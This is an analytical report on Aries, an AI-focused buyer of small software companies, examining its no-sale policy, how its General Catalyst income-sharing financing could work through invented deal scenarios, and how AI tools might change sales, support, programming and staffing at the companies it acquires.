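A private equity fund usually has to return money to its investors within about ten years, so it starts planning to sell a company within a few years of buying it. The approaching sale affects which projects the fund will pay for. The example company from earlier has EBITDA of $3.6 million and a valuation multiple of 20. If its owner spends an extra $1 million on rebuilding the product in the year before a sale, EBITDA falls to $2.6 million, and at the same multiple the price falls by $20 million. Buyers often agree to ignore unusual costs when they value a company, but the seller has to persuade them, so it is safer to postpone the project.

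An owner that never sells can start the project at any time, since it loses only the $1 million that year. This is the best argument for Aries's policy, and it applies especially to adding AI, which may take years to pay off. But the difference from a private equity fund is easy to exaggerate. A fund that improves a product early in its ownership is paid for years of future profit when it sells, so it also has good reason to invest if the results arrive before the sale.

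A permanent owner has a drawback for a founder who keeps some shares, because she can't expect a later sale of the company to cash them out. Suppose she owns all of the example company, worth $72 million, and sells 70% to a private equity fund for $50.4 million. If the fund later sells the whole company for $120 million, her remaining 30% brings her another $36 million. If she sells the 70% to Aries instead, and EBITDA is $6 million, her 30% would pay her at most $1.8 million a year. She would need at least 20 years to collect $36 million unless profits kept growing.

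She could instead ask Aries to promise to buy her remaining shares later at a price set by a formula. Such promises are common when a buyer takes a majority, but Aries hasn't said whether it makes them. If it does, it will owe its co-owners more as their companies improve.

The policy also makes Aries's work harder to judge. When a private equity fund sells a company, the buyer examines it and sets a price based on what it finds. Companies that stay in the group don't go through this, so outsiders can judge Aries only by the income its companies report, and Aries has not published any income figures so far. A permanent owner can also be slow to give up on a bad purchase, since selling it would break the promise not to sell.

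No published contract obliges Aries to keep the companies it buys. Its record doesn't prove much yet either, because it bought Workspace 365 less than two years before the December financing, and a typical private equity fund would still own the company too. Indefinite ownership has worked for Constellation Software, a Canadian group that has bought hundreds of small software companies and rarely sells one. The first serious test of Aries's promise will come in the early 2030s, when an ordinary fund would have sold these companies, or sooner if Aries runs short of money.

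### The reported move to larger companies

CFi.CN reports that Aries is negotiating to buy a company with $250 million in annual recurring revenue, but doesn't name it. The article paraphrases the founders without quoting them, so it may be a summary of an interview published elsewhere. Even if the talks are real, they could fail, as many such negotiations do.

A purchase of that size would add as much ARR as 13 to 17 of Aries's usual deals, or two or three years of buying at its past rate of about five or six deals a year. The acquired company would also be larger than the rest of the group combined, if CFi.CN's figures for past deals are roughly right. At $200,000 of revenue per employee, it would have 1,250 staff, about three times as many as Aries has now.

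Aries doesn't have to spend the new money on anything so large. At its past pace, it would need about a year and a half to find the six to eight companies of the usual size that $500 million might buy. But competition for small software companies has increased. Beacon, the rival that also promises not to sell the companies it buys, was buying roughly one a week by June 2026, according to *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up* (Dina, 2026). General Catalyst also led Beacon's $225 million round, so it now funds two buyers that may sometimes bid against each other. Aries could avoid some of this competition by buying larger companies, but it would then compete with private equity funds.

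Aries would also appeal less to sellers. A founder who has run a company for 25 years may accept a lower price from a buyer that promises to keep the name, the staff and the product. Companies with $250 million of ARR more often belong to private equity funds or public shareholders, who mostly want the highest price and care little about a permanent home for the company. Aries would probably have to match other bids.

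Mistakes would also cost more. If a company with ARR of $17.5 million loses a tenth of its revenue after joining Aries, the group loses $1.75 million a year. The same percentage loss at the larger company would be $25 million, more than the ARR of a typical past purchase. Nothing Aries is known to have done shows that it can run a company of that size, and its central team has so far worked with businesses small enough for a few engineers to make a difference.

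## How the same rule could finance the purchase of a company

Business Quarter reports that General Catalyst's return from Aries is linked to income from the businesses Aries buys. A rule made for marketing budgets therefore has to work for purchases of whole companies. A purchase resembles a marketing campaign in that the buyer pays a large sum at the start and collects subscription income for years afterwards. But a purchase takes longer to pay for itself, and the seller knows what the customers are worth.

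The real terms are private, so a hypothetical purchase is the best way to see how such a contract could work. The parties to any contract of this kind have to settle at least five questions.

| Question | Answer in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Which income counts? | Yearly cash flow: the cash left after running costs, tax and investment |
| What share does the fund take? | 70% |
| When does its claim end? | Once it has collected $60 million |
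| Can one company's income cover another's shortfall? | No |
| Who collects first if a bank has also lent money? | There is no bank loan |

### An invented purchase

Suppose Aries buys a company with $20 million of ARR for three times that amount, or $60 million. The fund advances 80% of the price, the same share it usually offers for marketing. That comes to $48 million, and Aries pays the other $12 million. The company produces $5 million of cash a year when Aries buys it.

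The next table shows what happens to the fund's money in three cases. Cash flow stays at $5 million in the flat case and shrinks by 10% a year in the shrinking case. In the growing case, ARR rises by 15% a year and the company turns 35% of ARR into cash.

| | Flat | Growing | Shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow in year 1 | $5 million | $8.05 million | $5 million |
| Fund's 70% in year 1 | $3.5 million | $5.6 million | $3.5 million |
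| Fund's total after 5 years | $17.5 million | $38 million | $14.3 million |
| Fund's total after 10 years | $35 million | $60 million | $22.8 million |
| When its claim ends | After 17 years | In year 7 | Never |
| Fund's return | About 2.6% a year | About 5% a year | A loss of at least $13 million |

The flat case is a single division: $60 million at $3.5 million a year takes 17.1 years.

In the growing case, ARR reaches $23 million in the first year. The company turns 35% of that, $8.05 million, into cash, and the fund takes $5.6 million. Its share then grows by 15% a year, to $6.5 million, $7.5 million, $8.6 million, $9.9 million and $11.3 million. That makes $49.3 million after six years, and the fund collects the last $10.7 million in year 7. Its yearly return is the rate *r* at which the payments are worth exactly what it advanced:

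48 = *P*₁/(1 + *r*) + *P*₂/(1 + *r*)² + … + *P*₇/(1 + *r*)⁷

Here *P*₁ is the first year's payment in millions of dollars, *P*₂ the second year's, and so on. The answer is a little over 5%.

In the shrinking case, the fund receives $3.5 million, then $3.15 million, then $2.84 million, with each payment 10% smaller than the last. However long the company survives, the payments total at most $35 million ($3.5 million ÷ 0.1), so the fund never recovers its $48 million.

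The growing case is also generous because it assumes that the company both grows and raises the share of ARR it keeps as cash from 25% at the time of purchase to 35%. If the margin stayed at 25% with the same growth, the fund would wait until year 9 and earn about 4% a year. CFi.CN reports that Aries's founders expect better cash flow to come mainly from growth and much less from cutting costs, so the lower margin may be closer to their plan.

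### Why marketing pays back faster

A cap of $60 million on a $48 million advance lets the fund collect up to 1.25 times its money. That is a return of about 12% a year if the average dollar comes back after two years, but much less if it takes seven or 17 years. Marketing advances come back quickly. Lemonade expected to repay within a year about 44% of what it owed General Catalyst at the end of 2025, and almost all the rest within three years, according to its *2025 Form 10-K*.

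The seller's price makes a bigger difference than the wait. Lemonade (2023) said it earned more than $3 of gross profit for every $1 it spent on winning customers. That is possible because new customers don't charge for joining, so the company keeps whatever they are worth above the cost of advertising. A financier can take 16% a year out of that profit and still leave plenty for the company.

The price of an established software company includes the value of its existing customers. In the example, Aries pays $60 million for a company that produces $5 million in cash a year, a return of 8.3% if nothing changes. No contract can give the fund a 12% return on its $48 million, because that would take $5.76 million a year, more than all the cash the company produces. Aries has to make up the difference by improving the company after buying it, or by buying companies for less than they are worth.

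### What small software companies cost

Three times ARR is a fairly low price by current standards. The *3Q25 SaaS M&A and Public Market Report* (2025) from Software Equity Group, an investment bank that advises on sales of software companies, reports a record 746 purchases of subscription software companies in the third quarter of 2025. The median price was 4.1 times the previous year's revenue, and the average was 5.4 times. Later figures vary with the kind of company in the sample.

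| What the figure covers | Median price | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of private software companies (Software Equity Group) | 4.0 times revenue | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Purchases in a sample with more small deals (Aventis) | 3.1 times revenue | First quarter of 2026 |
| Purchases by strategic buyers (Kroll) | 6.0 times revenue; 20.2 times EBITDA | Reported in August 2026 |
| Shares of listed software companies (Software Equity Group) | 4.1 times revenue | Third quarter of 2026 |

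The first two rows come from Peony's *SaaS Valuation Multiples in 2026* (2026), a comparison by a company that sells software to businesses preparing for a sale. The third comes from Kroll's *Global Software Sector Update* (2026). "Strategic" buyers are usually companies that buy others in or near their own industry. The last row comes from Software Equity Group's *Public SaaS Companies*. These multiples are based on the past year's revenue. A growing company's ARR is higher than that, so the same price is a slightly lower multiple of ARR.

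Aries usually targets small companies, so 3.1 times revenue is the most relevant figure in the table, though a company with very loyal customers would cost more. Peony also quotes a 2025 estimate of 4.8 times ARR for companies that have never taken outside investment, which include many founder-built ones. That estimate comes from a model and predates the 2026 fall in software prices. At 4 times ARR, the company in the example would cost $80 million and return 6.25% a year in the flat case.

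A more expensive purchase, such as one at the 20.2 times EBITDA in Kroll's figures, would be hard to finance this way. Until earnings grew, even a financier who supplied the whole price and took all the earnings would receive about 5% a year before tax, less than half of a 12% return.

Buyers pay the most for companies that are growing quickly. Listed companies growing by more than 30% a year traded at a median of 12.7 times revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 9.1 times a year earlier. Software Equity Group found that no other growth group's multiple had risen. An owner who got a company growing that fast could sell it and collect the gain at once, but Aries would have to wait for the cash.

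Prices also fell sharply in early 2026. Carta's *After the “SaaS-pocalypse,” a new era begins for PE-backed software companies* (2026) describes a "widespread plunge", and PitchBook's *Private Equity's Exposure to the Software Reckoning* (2026) links the risks to uncertainty about what AI will do to subscription software. Lower prices help a buyer only if the income lasts, and a company that costs half its 2021 price can still be too expensive for its cash flow. According to PitchBook, buyers had come to treat the peak prices of a few years ago as a benchmark, which made later prices feel like bargains.

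### Terms that would pay the fund 12%

A 12% return is a reasonable target for the fund. It is the low end of the second-hand estimate of the CVF's target, and it falls between the 16% cap in Lemonade's contract with General Catalyst and the roughly 10% cap in Lemonade's new contract with Hannover Re. The fund could try to reach 12% by changing any of four terms.

Raising the cap works only if the company grows. In the growing case, a cap of about $88 million, reached in year 9, would give the fund 12% a year. A 16% return would require a cap of about $121 million, two and a half times the $48 million advance. In the flat case, no cap is high enough, because payments of $3.5 million a year would return only 7.3% a year on the advance even if they never stopped.

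A larger share of the cash would help the fund less than one might expect. If the fund took all the cash in the growing case, payments would stop at the $60 million cap in year 6, so it would earn only 6.7% a year. In the flat case, taking all the cash for ever would earn it 10.4% a year. While the fund took everything, Aries would receive nothing and have little reason to look after the company.

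A lower price would help in every case, but in the flat case the fund could advance at most $19.8 million and still earn 12% within ten years. If the advance still covered 80% of the price, Aries would have to buy the company for less than $25 million, or 1.2 times ARR. Few sellers would agree to that when similar companies sell for three or four times revenue.

The most practical change is for the fund to advance less. For example, the price could stay at $60 million while the fund provides only $20 million of it and takes 70% of the cash up to a cap of $36 million.

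| Case | What happens to the fund's $20 million | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | It collects $36 million in just over 10 years | 12% a year |
| Growing | It collects $36 million in year 5 | About 22% a year |
| Shrinking | It recovers its $20 million in just over 8 years and keeps collecting | Up to 7.5% a year |

The fund now makes money in all three cases, although it would wait decades for the full 7.5% in the third. Aries has to find $40 million, more than three times as much as before.

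If Aries drew all $500 million, a 12% return would cost it $60 million a year before it repaid any principal. With a cash margin of 25% and a 70% share for the fund, Aries would need companies with combined ARR of about $343 million to produce that sum. At three times ARR, those companies would cost about $1 billion, twice what General Catalyst is providing. So either Aries will pay for a large part of its purchases with other money, General Catalyst can also collect from the companies Aries already owned, or both firms expect a lot of growth.

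### Which income, and whose

Whether the fund has a claim on revenue or cash flow determines who pays for the AI work. In the flat case, 70% of cash flow and 17.5% of revenue are the same amount, $3.5 million a year. Suppose Aries spends an extra $2 million a year on engineers to rebuild the product, and revenue hasn't changed yet. Cash flow falls to $3 million. A fund with a claim on cash flow receives $2.1 million, so it bears $1.4 million of the cost that year. A fund with a claim on revenue still receives $3.5 million, and Aries has to find the missing $500,000 elsewhere.

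A financier with a claim on cash flow would therefore want some say over spending. It would also want to limit what Aries can charge each company for using AriesOne, since Aries could otherwise take cash out as a fee before the fund took its share. A claim on revenue avoids both problems and is easier to check, which may be why Lemonade's contract uses premiums. But it is hard on an owner who plans to spend heavily in the first few years.

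The contract also has to specify which customers' payments the CVF can collect from. Normally, these are only the customers its money helped to win. The closest equivalent in a purchase would be the customers the company had on the day Aries bought it. If retention is 90% and prices don't rise, their payments shrink by 10% a year. This is the shrinking case, unless those customers become cheaper to serve over time. A workable contract would probably have to include new customers and price rises, although these depend much more on how well Aries runs the company.

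Pooling several companies changes the result even more. Suppose Aries uses $144 million from the fund to make three purchases like the one in the example, and one company grows, one stays flat and one shrinks. If each company has its own $60 million cap, the fund has collected about $122 million by the end of year 11 and can never collect more than $155 million. If the three share a single cap of $180 million, the fund collects the full $180 million by year 11, because the growing company keeps paying after it has paid $60 million.

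Lemonade's contract rules out pooling between months. A fund that finances purchases has more reason to ask for pooling, because bad luck averages out less across a few companies than across thousands of policyholders. Pooling would suit Aries less, because cash from its best company would go toward covering the losses on a bad purchase.

Pooling would also be awkward where Aries has co-owners. Atea, the other main owner of AppXite, has no obvious reason to let Aries use AppXite's cash to buy another business.

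Bank debt creates a simpler conflict over who gets paid first. If Aries borrowed its $12 million from a bank at 10% over five years, it would owe about $3.2 million a year. In the flat case, if the bank collected first, $1.8 million would remain, and the fund's 70% share would be $1.3 million. If the fund collected its $3.5 million first, the bank would receive less than half of what it was owed. Whichever was paid second would charge more or refuse the deal.

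### Selling shares, borrowing, or sharing income

Aries could also have raised the $48 million by selling shares or taking an ordinary loan. In each case Aries puts in $12 million of its own money, and the next comparison shows how much cash it would keep from the company in the first ten years. The share buyers pay $48 million for 80% of the company. The loan charges 10% interest, and Aries repays it in ten equal yearly payments of $7.8 million. The income-sharing deal is capped at $88 million, which pays the fund 12% in the growing case.

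| Source of the $48 million | Growing | Flat | Shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling 80% of the shares | $33 million | $10 million | $6.5 million |
| Loan with fixed payments | $85 million | Aries can't make the first payment from the company's cash | The same |
| 70% of cash flow, up to $88 million | $75 million | $15 million | $10 million |

In the growing case, selling shares is by far the most expensive choice. Aries keeps only a fifth of the cash, and after ten years it owns a fifth of a company whose ARR is about $81 million. With the loan or the income-sharing deal, it owns the whole company and owes nothing more.

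If the company grows, the loan leaves Aries with about $10 million more than the income-sharing deal, though the company's first-year cash barely covers the loan payment. In the other two cases, the cash falls $2.8 million short in the first year, and Aries would have to add money every year or let the lender take the company. Under the income-sharing deal, payments fall when cash flow does, so the fund bears most of the loss. In the shrinking case, the fund has collected less than half of its $48 million after ten years, while Aries has recovered $10 million of its $12 million.

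The extra $10 million is therefore something like an insurance premium. A buyer who was sure of growth would take the loan if a bank offered one, so the fund has reason to suspect that the buyers keenest to share income have doubts about what they are buying.

A bank probably wouldn't offer this loan. Even if all of the flat company's cash went to the lender for ten years, it would repay a loan of only about $31 million at 10%, and careful lenders want a margin for error. The 10% is an assumption, because lenders rarely publish what they charge for purchases of this size. It is close to what Lemonade would pay Hannover Re if three-year US government debt yielded 4%. Software companies may have to pay more while investors doubt how long their income will last. At 12%, the yearly payment on the original loan would rise to $8.5 million, more cash than even the growing company produces in its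 first year.

With the original $60 million cap, Aries would keep $103 million in the growing case, more than with any other choice. But 5% is too little for a financier to earn for so much risk. If General Catalyst agreed to similar terms, the deal would favor Aries at the expense of the fund's investors.

### General Catalyst's own test

In its essay on the fund, General Catalyst recommended this kind of money for spending with a predictable return over two or three years. It said companies should sell shares to pay for "investments in product, engineering, new markets".

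Buying existing revenue passes part of this test, since an old company's renewal records can be a better guide than a forecast of how next month's advertising will perform. But it fails on timing, because even the growing company in the example takes seven years to repay an 80% advance, and a lot can happen to a software product in that time.

The essay also compares the fund to a lender that finances a machine and ties the loan to the machine's value. Such a lender can usually take and sell the machine if the borrower stops paying. In the flat case, the fund has collected $17.5 million after five years. If the company could still be sold for $60 million, the proceeds would cover the remaining $42.5 million of the fund's cap. But Aries has promised founders that it won't sell their companies. Neither side has said whether General Catalyst has the right to force a sale. That right would weaken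 the promise, but without it General Catalyst lacks a protection that many lenders would insist on.

Rebuilding products with AI fits the test badly because it is the kind of engineering that, according to the essay, shareholders should pay for. Aries Global still plans to spend some of the new money on it. Taking Work 365 further into Europe also looks like entering a new market. A capped return suits such projects poorly because the fund receives only its fixed sum even if a rebuilt product does very well, but can lose most of its advance if the work goes wrong and customers leave.

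The best reply is that General Catalyst doesn't have to bet on the AI work. It can base its advance on the income a company already has, as with the $20 million advance above, and leave Aries to pay for the engineering and the rest of the purchase. Five engineers at $200,000 each would cost only $1 million a year, a sixtieth of the purchase price in the example. The fund collects sooner if their work succeeds, but revenue from existing customers may still repay the advance even if the work achieves nothing.

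This is a good answer if the advances are small and customers keep renewing roughly as they have before. But if AI makes rival products so cheap that past renewals no longer predict future ones, even a cautious advance could lose money. Aries would also have to contribute much more. At $20 million per company, $500 million would help buy 25 companies, and Aries would have to supply the other $1 billion. That would take five years at the $200 million a year it says it invests.

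## How AI is added to an acquired company, and what it changes

In the flat example above, the fund waits 17 years to collect its money. Aries needs the companies it buys to earn more than the one in that example, and it expects much of the extra earnings to come from AI. Its shared platform, AriesOne, takes over some routine work at each company, while Aries engineers build AI into the company's products.

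### AriesOne and the engineers

Aries has not published a technical description of AriesOne. The best guide is its job advertisements, which describe an internal AI platform without using the name. They mostly show what Aries wanted to build, so they are weak evidence of what already works. (Aeries Technology's *AeriesOne* is an unrelated product with almost the same name.)

In an undated job advertisement, *AI Platform Engineer*, Aries sought someone to build systems for running AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Some agents would contact potential customers, some would respond to people who get in touch, and others would do internal work. Engineers would quickly test simple agents and move the successful ones into the shared platform, which would also help bring newly acquired companies into the group.

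A group's advantage over a single small company comes from sharing the platform. Suppose an agent costs $300,000 to build and saves each company that uses it $60,000 a year. One company would need five years to recover the cost, while ten would need six months. But the ten companies keep their customer records in different systems and sell in different ways. If connecting the agent to each company costs another $50,000, the group would need 16 months to recover the total cost.

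The central team is small for this task. Aries planned to hire about 20 engineers over 12 months, according to its *Head of Engineering*, also undated. At $200,000 each, they would cost $4 million a year, or $400,000 for each of ten companies. That is 11% of the example company's $3.6 million EBITDA, so the platform has to add at least that much before Aries gains anything.

Forward-deployed engineers do the work that a shared platform can't. They work inside a customer's or acquired company's team to build AI into its work or product. The data company Palantir made the role well known, and Aries has former Palantir staff on its senior team, according to Add-On Products. In OpenAI's job advertisement *Forward Deployed Engineer*, the engineer finds out what a customer needs, designs and builds the system, and gets it into daily use. OpenAI judges the result partly by whether people use the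 system and whether their work measurably changes.

OpenAI's engineers work for outside customers, whereas Aries sends its engineers to companies it owns. Aries doesn't have to sell their time, and it keeps its share of any gains from their work. But an outside customer stops paying for an engineer who isn't helping, and without that check, Aries has to notice the problem itself.

These engineers may also become harder to hire. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has announced a $1 billion investment to place thousands of them with customers, according to TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* (2026).

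### Work 365 and faster onboarding

The method is easiest to follow at Work 365, which sells billing software to resellers. Business Quarter reports that Aries plans to use AI to help set up these resellers, and Work 365 has published how it sets them up today.

Work 365's *Onboard With Confidence* gives a typical onboarding time of four to six weeks, with a dedicated manager for each customer. Small resellers can finish in two weeks, and large ones operating in several regions need six to eight. The times in the next table come from Work 365, but the last column is a guess because neither company has described the planned AI tool.

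| Step | Time now | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the reseller's Microsoft account, customer records and accounting system | 3 to 5 days | Find missing settings and records that don't match |
| Set up contracts, tax rules and invoice templates | 1 to 2 weeks | Read old contracts and invoices and propose the settings |
| Run the first invoices and check them | 1 to 2 weeks | Compare them with the old system's invoices and explain any differences |

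Work 365's cheapest subscription is $699 a month. If setting up a customer takes 60 hours of staff time at $60 an hour, it costs $3,600, or more than five months of that subscription. An AI tool that halved the hours would save $1,800 per customer, or $360,000 a year if Work 365 gained 200 customers annually. If those customers also started paying two weeks earlier, Work 365 would collect about $65,000 more a year.

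The $360,000 doesn't automatically appear in the accounts, because the managers' salaries stay the same when they finish sooner. Work 365 gains only if more resellers are waiting to join than its managers can handle, if the managers spend the saved time on other work that earns money, or if it employs fewer managers. Wherever AI saves time, Aries has the same choice between using that time to grow and employing fewer people to save money.

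Poor data could limit how many hours the tool saves. Work 365 warns that the duration depends on data quality and makes customers responsible for cleaning up their records. An AI tool can flag a mismatch between two price lists, but someone at the reseller has to know which is right. Aries already owns DQ Global, which could help by removing duplicate records from Dynamics, the Microsoft software that Work 365 runs on. Neither company has announced a plan to combine the products.

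Mistakes would also be expensive. TSG, a Work 365 customer, manages more than 15,000 subscriptions for about 1,400 clients. If an AI tool set up 1% of those subscriptions incorrectly, at least 150 would be wrong, and the errors would repeat on every invoice until someone noticed. Work 365 already checks trial invoices before customers switch from another billing system, and it would need to keep doing so.

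### What each kind of work costs

The example company from earlier has 500 customers paying $36,000 each, and running costs of $14.4 million. The next table gives an invented but plausible breakdown of those costs to show how much money is at stake in the rest of the business.

| Work | Yearly cost | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and marketing | $4.5 million | More new customers for the same spending |
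| Product development | $4.5 million | More releases, or the same number with fewer hours |
| Customer support | $2.7 million | Fewer hours per question, and perhaps better retention |
| Hosting, administration and other costs | $2.7 million | Fewer hours of office work, but higher bills for running AI models |

### Sales

Aries appears to start with sales. Aries Global's *GTM Engineer* (GTM means "go to market") is a job advertisement for someone to automate sales tasks, including building lists of possible customers, researching them, running outbound campaigns and updating customer records. Salespeople often do this work by hand, so automating it gives them more time to talk to buyers.

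The only published result comes from Business Central Insights, which makes reporting software for Microsoft's business management program, Business Central. Aries bought a majority of the company in October 2024, before Workspace 365 joined the group, making it the earliest of Aries's eight known purchases. The company doubled its "conversion efficiency" in the first quarter of the partnership, according to the announcement.

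That probably means the share of interested people who became customers doubled, but the announcement doesn't define the term or give the numbers behind it. An increase from one sale per 100 enquiries to two would count as doubling. Aries also helped change the company's prices, customer database, marketing campaigns and reseller programme, so AI may have caused only part of the improvement.

A real improvement in sales would be valuable. Suppose the example company wins 50 customers a year with its $4.5 million, a customer acquisition cost of $90,000. With 10% churn it also loses 50 customers a year, so its customer count stays the same. If it won 75 customers with the same spending, the acquisition cost would fall to $60,000 and ARR would grow by $900,000, or 5%.

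A small market can prevent this. A company that sells billing software to a few thousand resellers gains little by sending them ten times as many emails, and may annoy them. Competitors can also subscribe to the same tools, as Aries's advertisement lists HubSpot, Apollo and Zapier.

Good studies of AI in business software sales are scarce, and the closest large experiment is from online retail. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI in seven customer-facing processes at an international shopping platform, with millions of users and products assigned at random. Sales rose 0% to 16.3%, depending on the process, mainly because more visitors bought something.

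These percentages don't transfer to Aries, because a shopper can decide in minutes while a hospital buying security software may take months. The pattern may be more useful, since the gains depended on how much AI improved on what the company already did. That suggests founder-built companies with weak sales teams have the most to gain, though they might also gain a lot from hiring an experienced sales manager without adding AI.

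### Customer support

The evidence for customer support is better. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and the agents decided whether to use them. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average.

At the example company, a 15% improvement would let staff answer the same questions in 13% fewer hours, worth about $350,000 a year. Running the models would probably cost much less. If customers ask 50,000 questions a year, the company now spends $54 on support for each one. At 50 cents per AI answer, running the models would cost $25,000 a year.

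Aries's companies could gain less than 15%, because the less experienced agents in the study improved most. The most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. A small software company that has sold the same product for 25 years may have a support team that already knows it very well. But the assistant in the study dates from around 2020. Newer systems can answer many questions without a human agent, and Aries could save much more if those answers are reliable.

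Wrong answers can quickly cancel the saving. If poor support reduced retention at the example company by two percentage points, the company would lose $360,000 of revenue in the first year, slightly more than it had saved. The danger is greatest for products like those of IS Decisions, where bad advice about login settings could lock out a hospital's staff or let in an intruder. Dina (2026) reported in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* that Aries's rival Beacon has bought a company that tests AI systems for failures and will use it across 45 software businesses.

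Better support could also raise revenue if faster answers persuade customers to stay. Two extra percentage points of retention would be worth the same $360,000 in the first year, and more later as those customers kept renewing.

### Programming

AI has changed programming more visibly than support or sales. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer (proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before accepting) did double, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

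This is good evidence that developers can produce more code without an obvious fall in quality, but weaker evidence of the code's value. When managers set a target for output, developers have a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, which raises the count. And developers usually reverse a change because it breaks something, so a feature that works but interests nobody would stay in the product.

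Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked beyond coding to software releases and downloads. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reported their finding that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

The gap exists because writing code is only one part of making software. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and get it to customers, so when coding speeds up, work piles up at the next step.

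For Aries, the last step matters most because General Catalyst's return depends on customers' payments. If the example company's developers make 30% more releases but no customer pays more, stays longer or joins because of them, revenue doesn't change and EBITDA falls by the cost of the AI tools.

The same finding is much more favourable for an owner who wants to cut costs. A team that can make 30% more releases could make the original number in about 23% fewer hours. At the example company, that would save about $1 million a year and raise EBITDA by 29%. The programming studies therefore support a plan to save money more directly than a plan to grow, although Aries's founders reportedly emphasise growth.

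Downloads, however, are an imperfect measure for subscription software, since a new feature may persuade an existing customer to renew without downloading anything the researchers would count. A feature that an established company's customers have requested for years may also be worth more than the average new release. If Aries buys companies with long lists of such requests and too few developers to meet them, extra programming capacity could bring in revenue. Aries would have to choose those features carefully, which is a good job for an engineer who works closely with the company.

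Old code can slow this down. Some of Aries's companies are more than 25 years old, and products of that age often contain parts that nobody fully understands. AI can help engineers read and replace such code, but they still have to check that the new version works for every customer. When Aries bought IS Decisions, the company explained that its software installs directly on customers' Windows servers. It can't earn money from a customer for a new feature until that customer's IT department installs the update.

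In another job advertisement, *Core Software Engineer*, Aries Global asks for code that directly improves "revenue, retention, or product velocity". Product velocity, the speed at which a team improves its software, is the closest of the three to what He and colleagues measured. Unlike revenue or retention, it can increase for a long time without the company earning more.

### New features that customers might pay for

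Aries and the companies it has bought have announced several AI features. None of the announcements gives a price or a release date.

| Company | Planned feature | How it could earn money |
|---|---|---|
| IS Decisions | Login checks that adapt to risk, and analysis of users' behaviour | A more expensive version, or better retention |
| Dock 365 | Analysis of contract clauses and risks | A higher price, justified by lawyers' time saved |
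| Business Central Insights | Forecasts and alerts about unusual figures | Extra modules for particular industries or jobs |
| DQ Global | Packages of data prepared for AI systems | A new product for existing customers |

Not all of this work is due to Aries. Dock 365 already offered AI search and summaries when Aries bought it, and described its work on clauses and risks as "ongoing". It is hard to tell how much Aries has changed what these companies release, because we don't know what they would have released alone.

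An AI feature can make or lose money depending on how the company charges for it. Suppose the example company offers one for an extra 10%, or $3,600 a year, and 30% of its customers buy it. If running the models costs $720 a year per customer, the company brings in $540,000 and keeps $432,000. If competitors give the feature away and the company has to do the same for all 500 customers, it loses $360,000 a year, a tenth of its EBITDA. The free feature would have to raise retention by two percentage points to pay for itself in the first year.

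Ordinary software costs little more to run when a customer uses it twice as much. But a company that pays an AI provider for each request, while charging a fixed subscription, can lose money on its heaviest users. It can limit use or charge for each request, though customers used to a fixed price may dislike either change.

Customers are more willing to pay for software when they can see how much it saves them. Work 365 reports that one customer, TSG, needed four fewer people in finance operations after it began using Work 365's billing software. If each would have cost $60,000 a year, TSG saved $240,000 a year. Savings like that give Work 365 room to raise its price, and if AI increases them, it can charge for part of the increase. But the example comes from Work 365's own marketing, and the saving came from its existing software, not the planned AI tool.

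### Growth or savings

Aries's founders reportedly say cash flow will improve mainly through growth, which depends on engineers building AI into products so that revenue rises faster. CFi.CN gives no figures to support this. Aries would also want the founders of companies it hopes to buy to hear this claim, since many won't sell to a buyer who plans to dismiss their staff.

Growth suits an owner who never sells, because a company can keep adding customers after it has made all the cuts it can. If the example company cuts its running costs by an eighth, its EBITDA rises at once from $3.6 million to $5.4 million and stays there. If it instead grows revenue by 10% a year and keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, its EBITDA passes $5.4 million in the second year and reaches about $10.2 million in the fifth. If it keeps only 40 cents, its EBITDA passes $5.4 million in the third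 year.

EBITDA alone can't show which route a company took. All three companies in the next table began with $18 million of revenue and $14.4 million of costs.

| What the company did | Revenue | Running costs | EBITDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won 83 more customers | $21 million | $15.6 million | $5.4 million |
| Raised prices by 10% and lost nobody | $19.8 million | $14.4 million | $5.4 million |
| Cut costs by an eighth | $18 million | $12.6 million | $5.4 million |

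The price rise would also count as growth, although it needs no AI. Many founder-run companies charge long-standing customers less than those customers would pay, and raising prices is one of the simplest things a new owner can do. Aries's work at Business Central Insights included new pricing. A price rise can be sensible, but it becomes harder to repeat each year, and customers who feel trapped may look for alternatives.

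To support the founders' claim, Aries would have to publish each company's ARR at purchase and a year or two later, excluding revenue from newly bought businesses. It would also have to show how much of the growth came from price rises rather than new customers or extra sales, along with each company's retention, staff numbers and running costs. Those costs would have to include the company's share of spending on AriesOne and the central engineers. Otherwise its profit would look higher because the group pays some of its bills.

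Aries has published none of these figures. The doubled conversion efficiency at Business Central Insights is consistent with growth, but the measure is undefined and so far comes from only one company.

Aries's slogan, "Acquire. Accelerate. Autonomize.", also suggests that savings are a bigger part of the plan than the founders' claim implies. Accelerating a company can mean growing it, but "autonomize" means having AI agents run its operations, which usually reduces the hours people work. Growth and labour savings can be compatible if those people move to other useful jobs. The founders may be right about where most of the cash will come from, but Aries intends to save labour as well.

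### Jobs at the acquired companies

Little is known about how Aries's purchases affect employees. The announcements mention senior managers, most of whom stay, but contain almost nothing about other staff. None includes a promise to keep jobs, and no published figures compare any company's headcount before and after Aries bought it.

The group's total of more than 400 employees doesn't show whether the companies it owns are losing jobs. If Aries bought a company with 50 employees and cut ten jobs elsewhere, the total would still rise by 40. The hiring planned for London, New York and Berlin doesn't show this either, because the group could add jobs at its main offices while losing them at companies it owns elsewhere, such as DQ Global in Portsmouth, Add-On Products in Vejle, AppXite in Riga and IS Decisions in Biarritz.

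Jobs in support and sales administration are the most exposed, since AriesOne automates parts of both. Developers may be safer while Aries wants more product work, although an owner short of cash would be tempted by the possible saving on programming. Drew wrote that Aries would strengthen DQ Global's customer service and add to its sales capacity, which could mean more staff, more automation or both.

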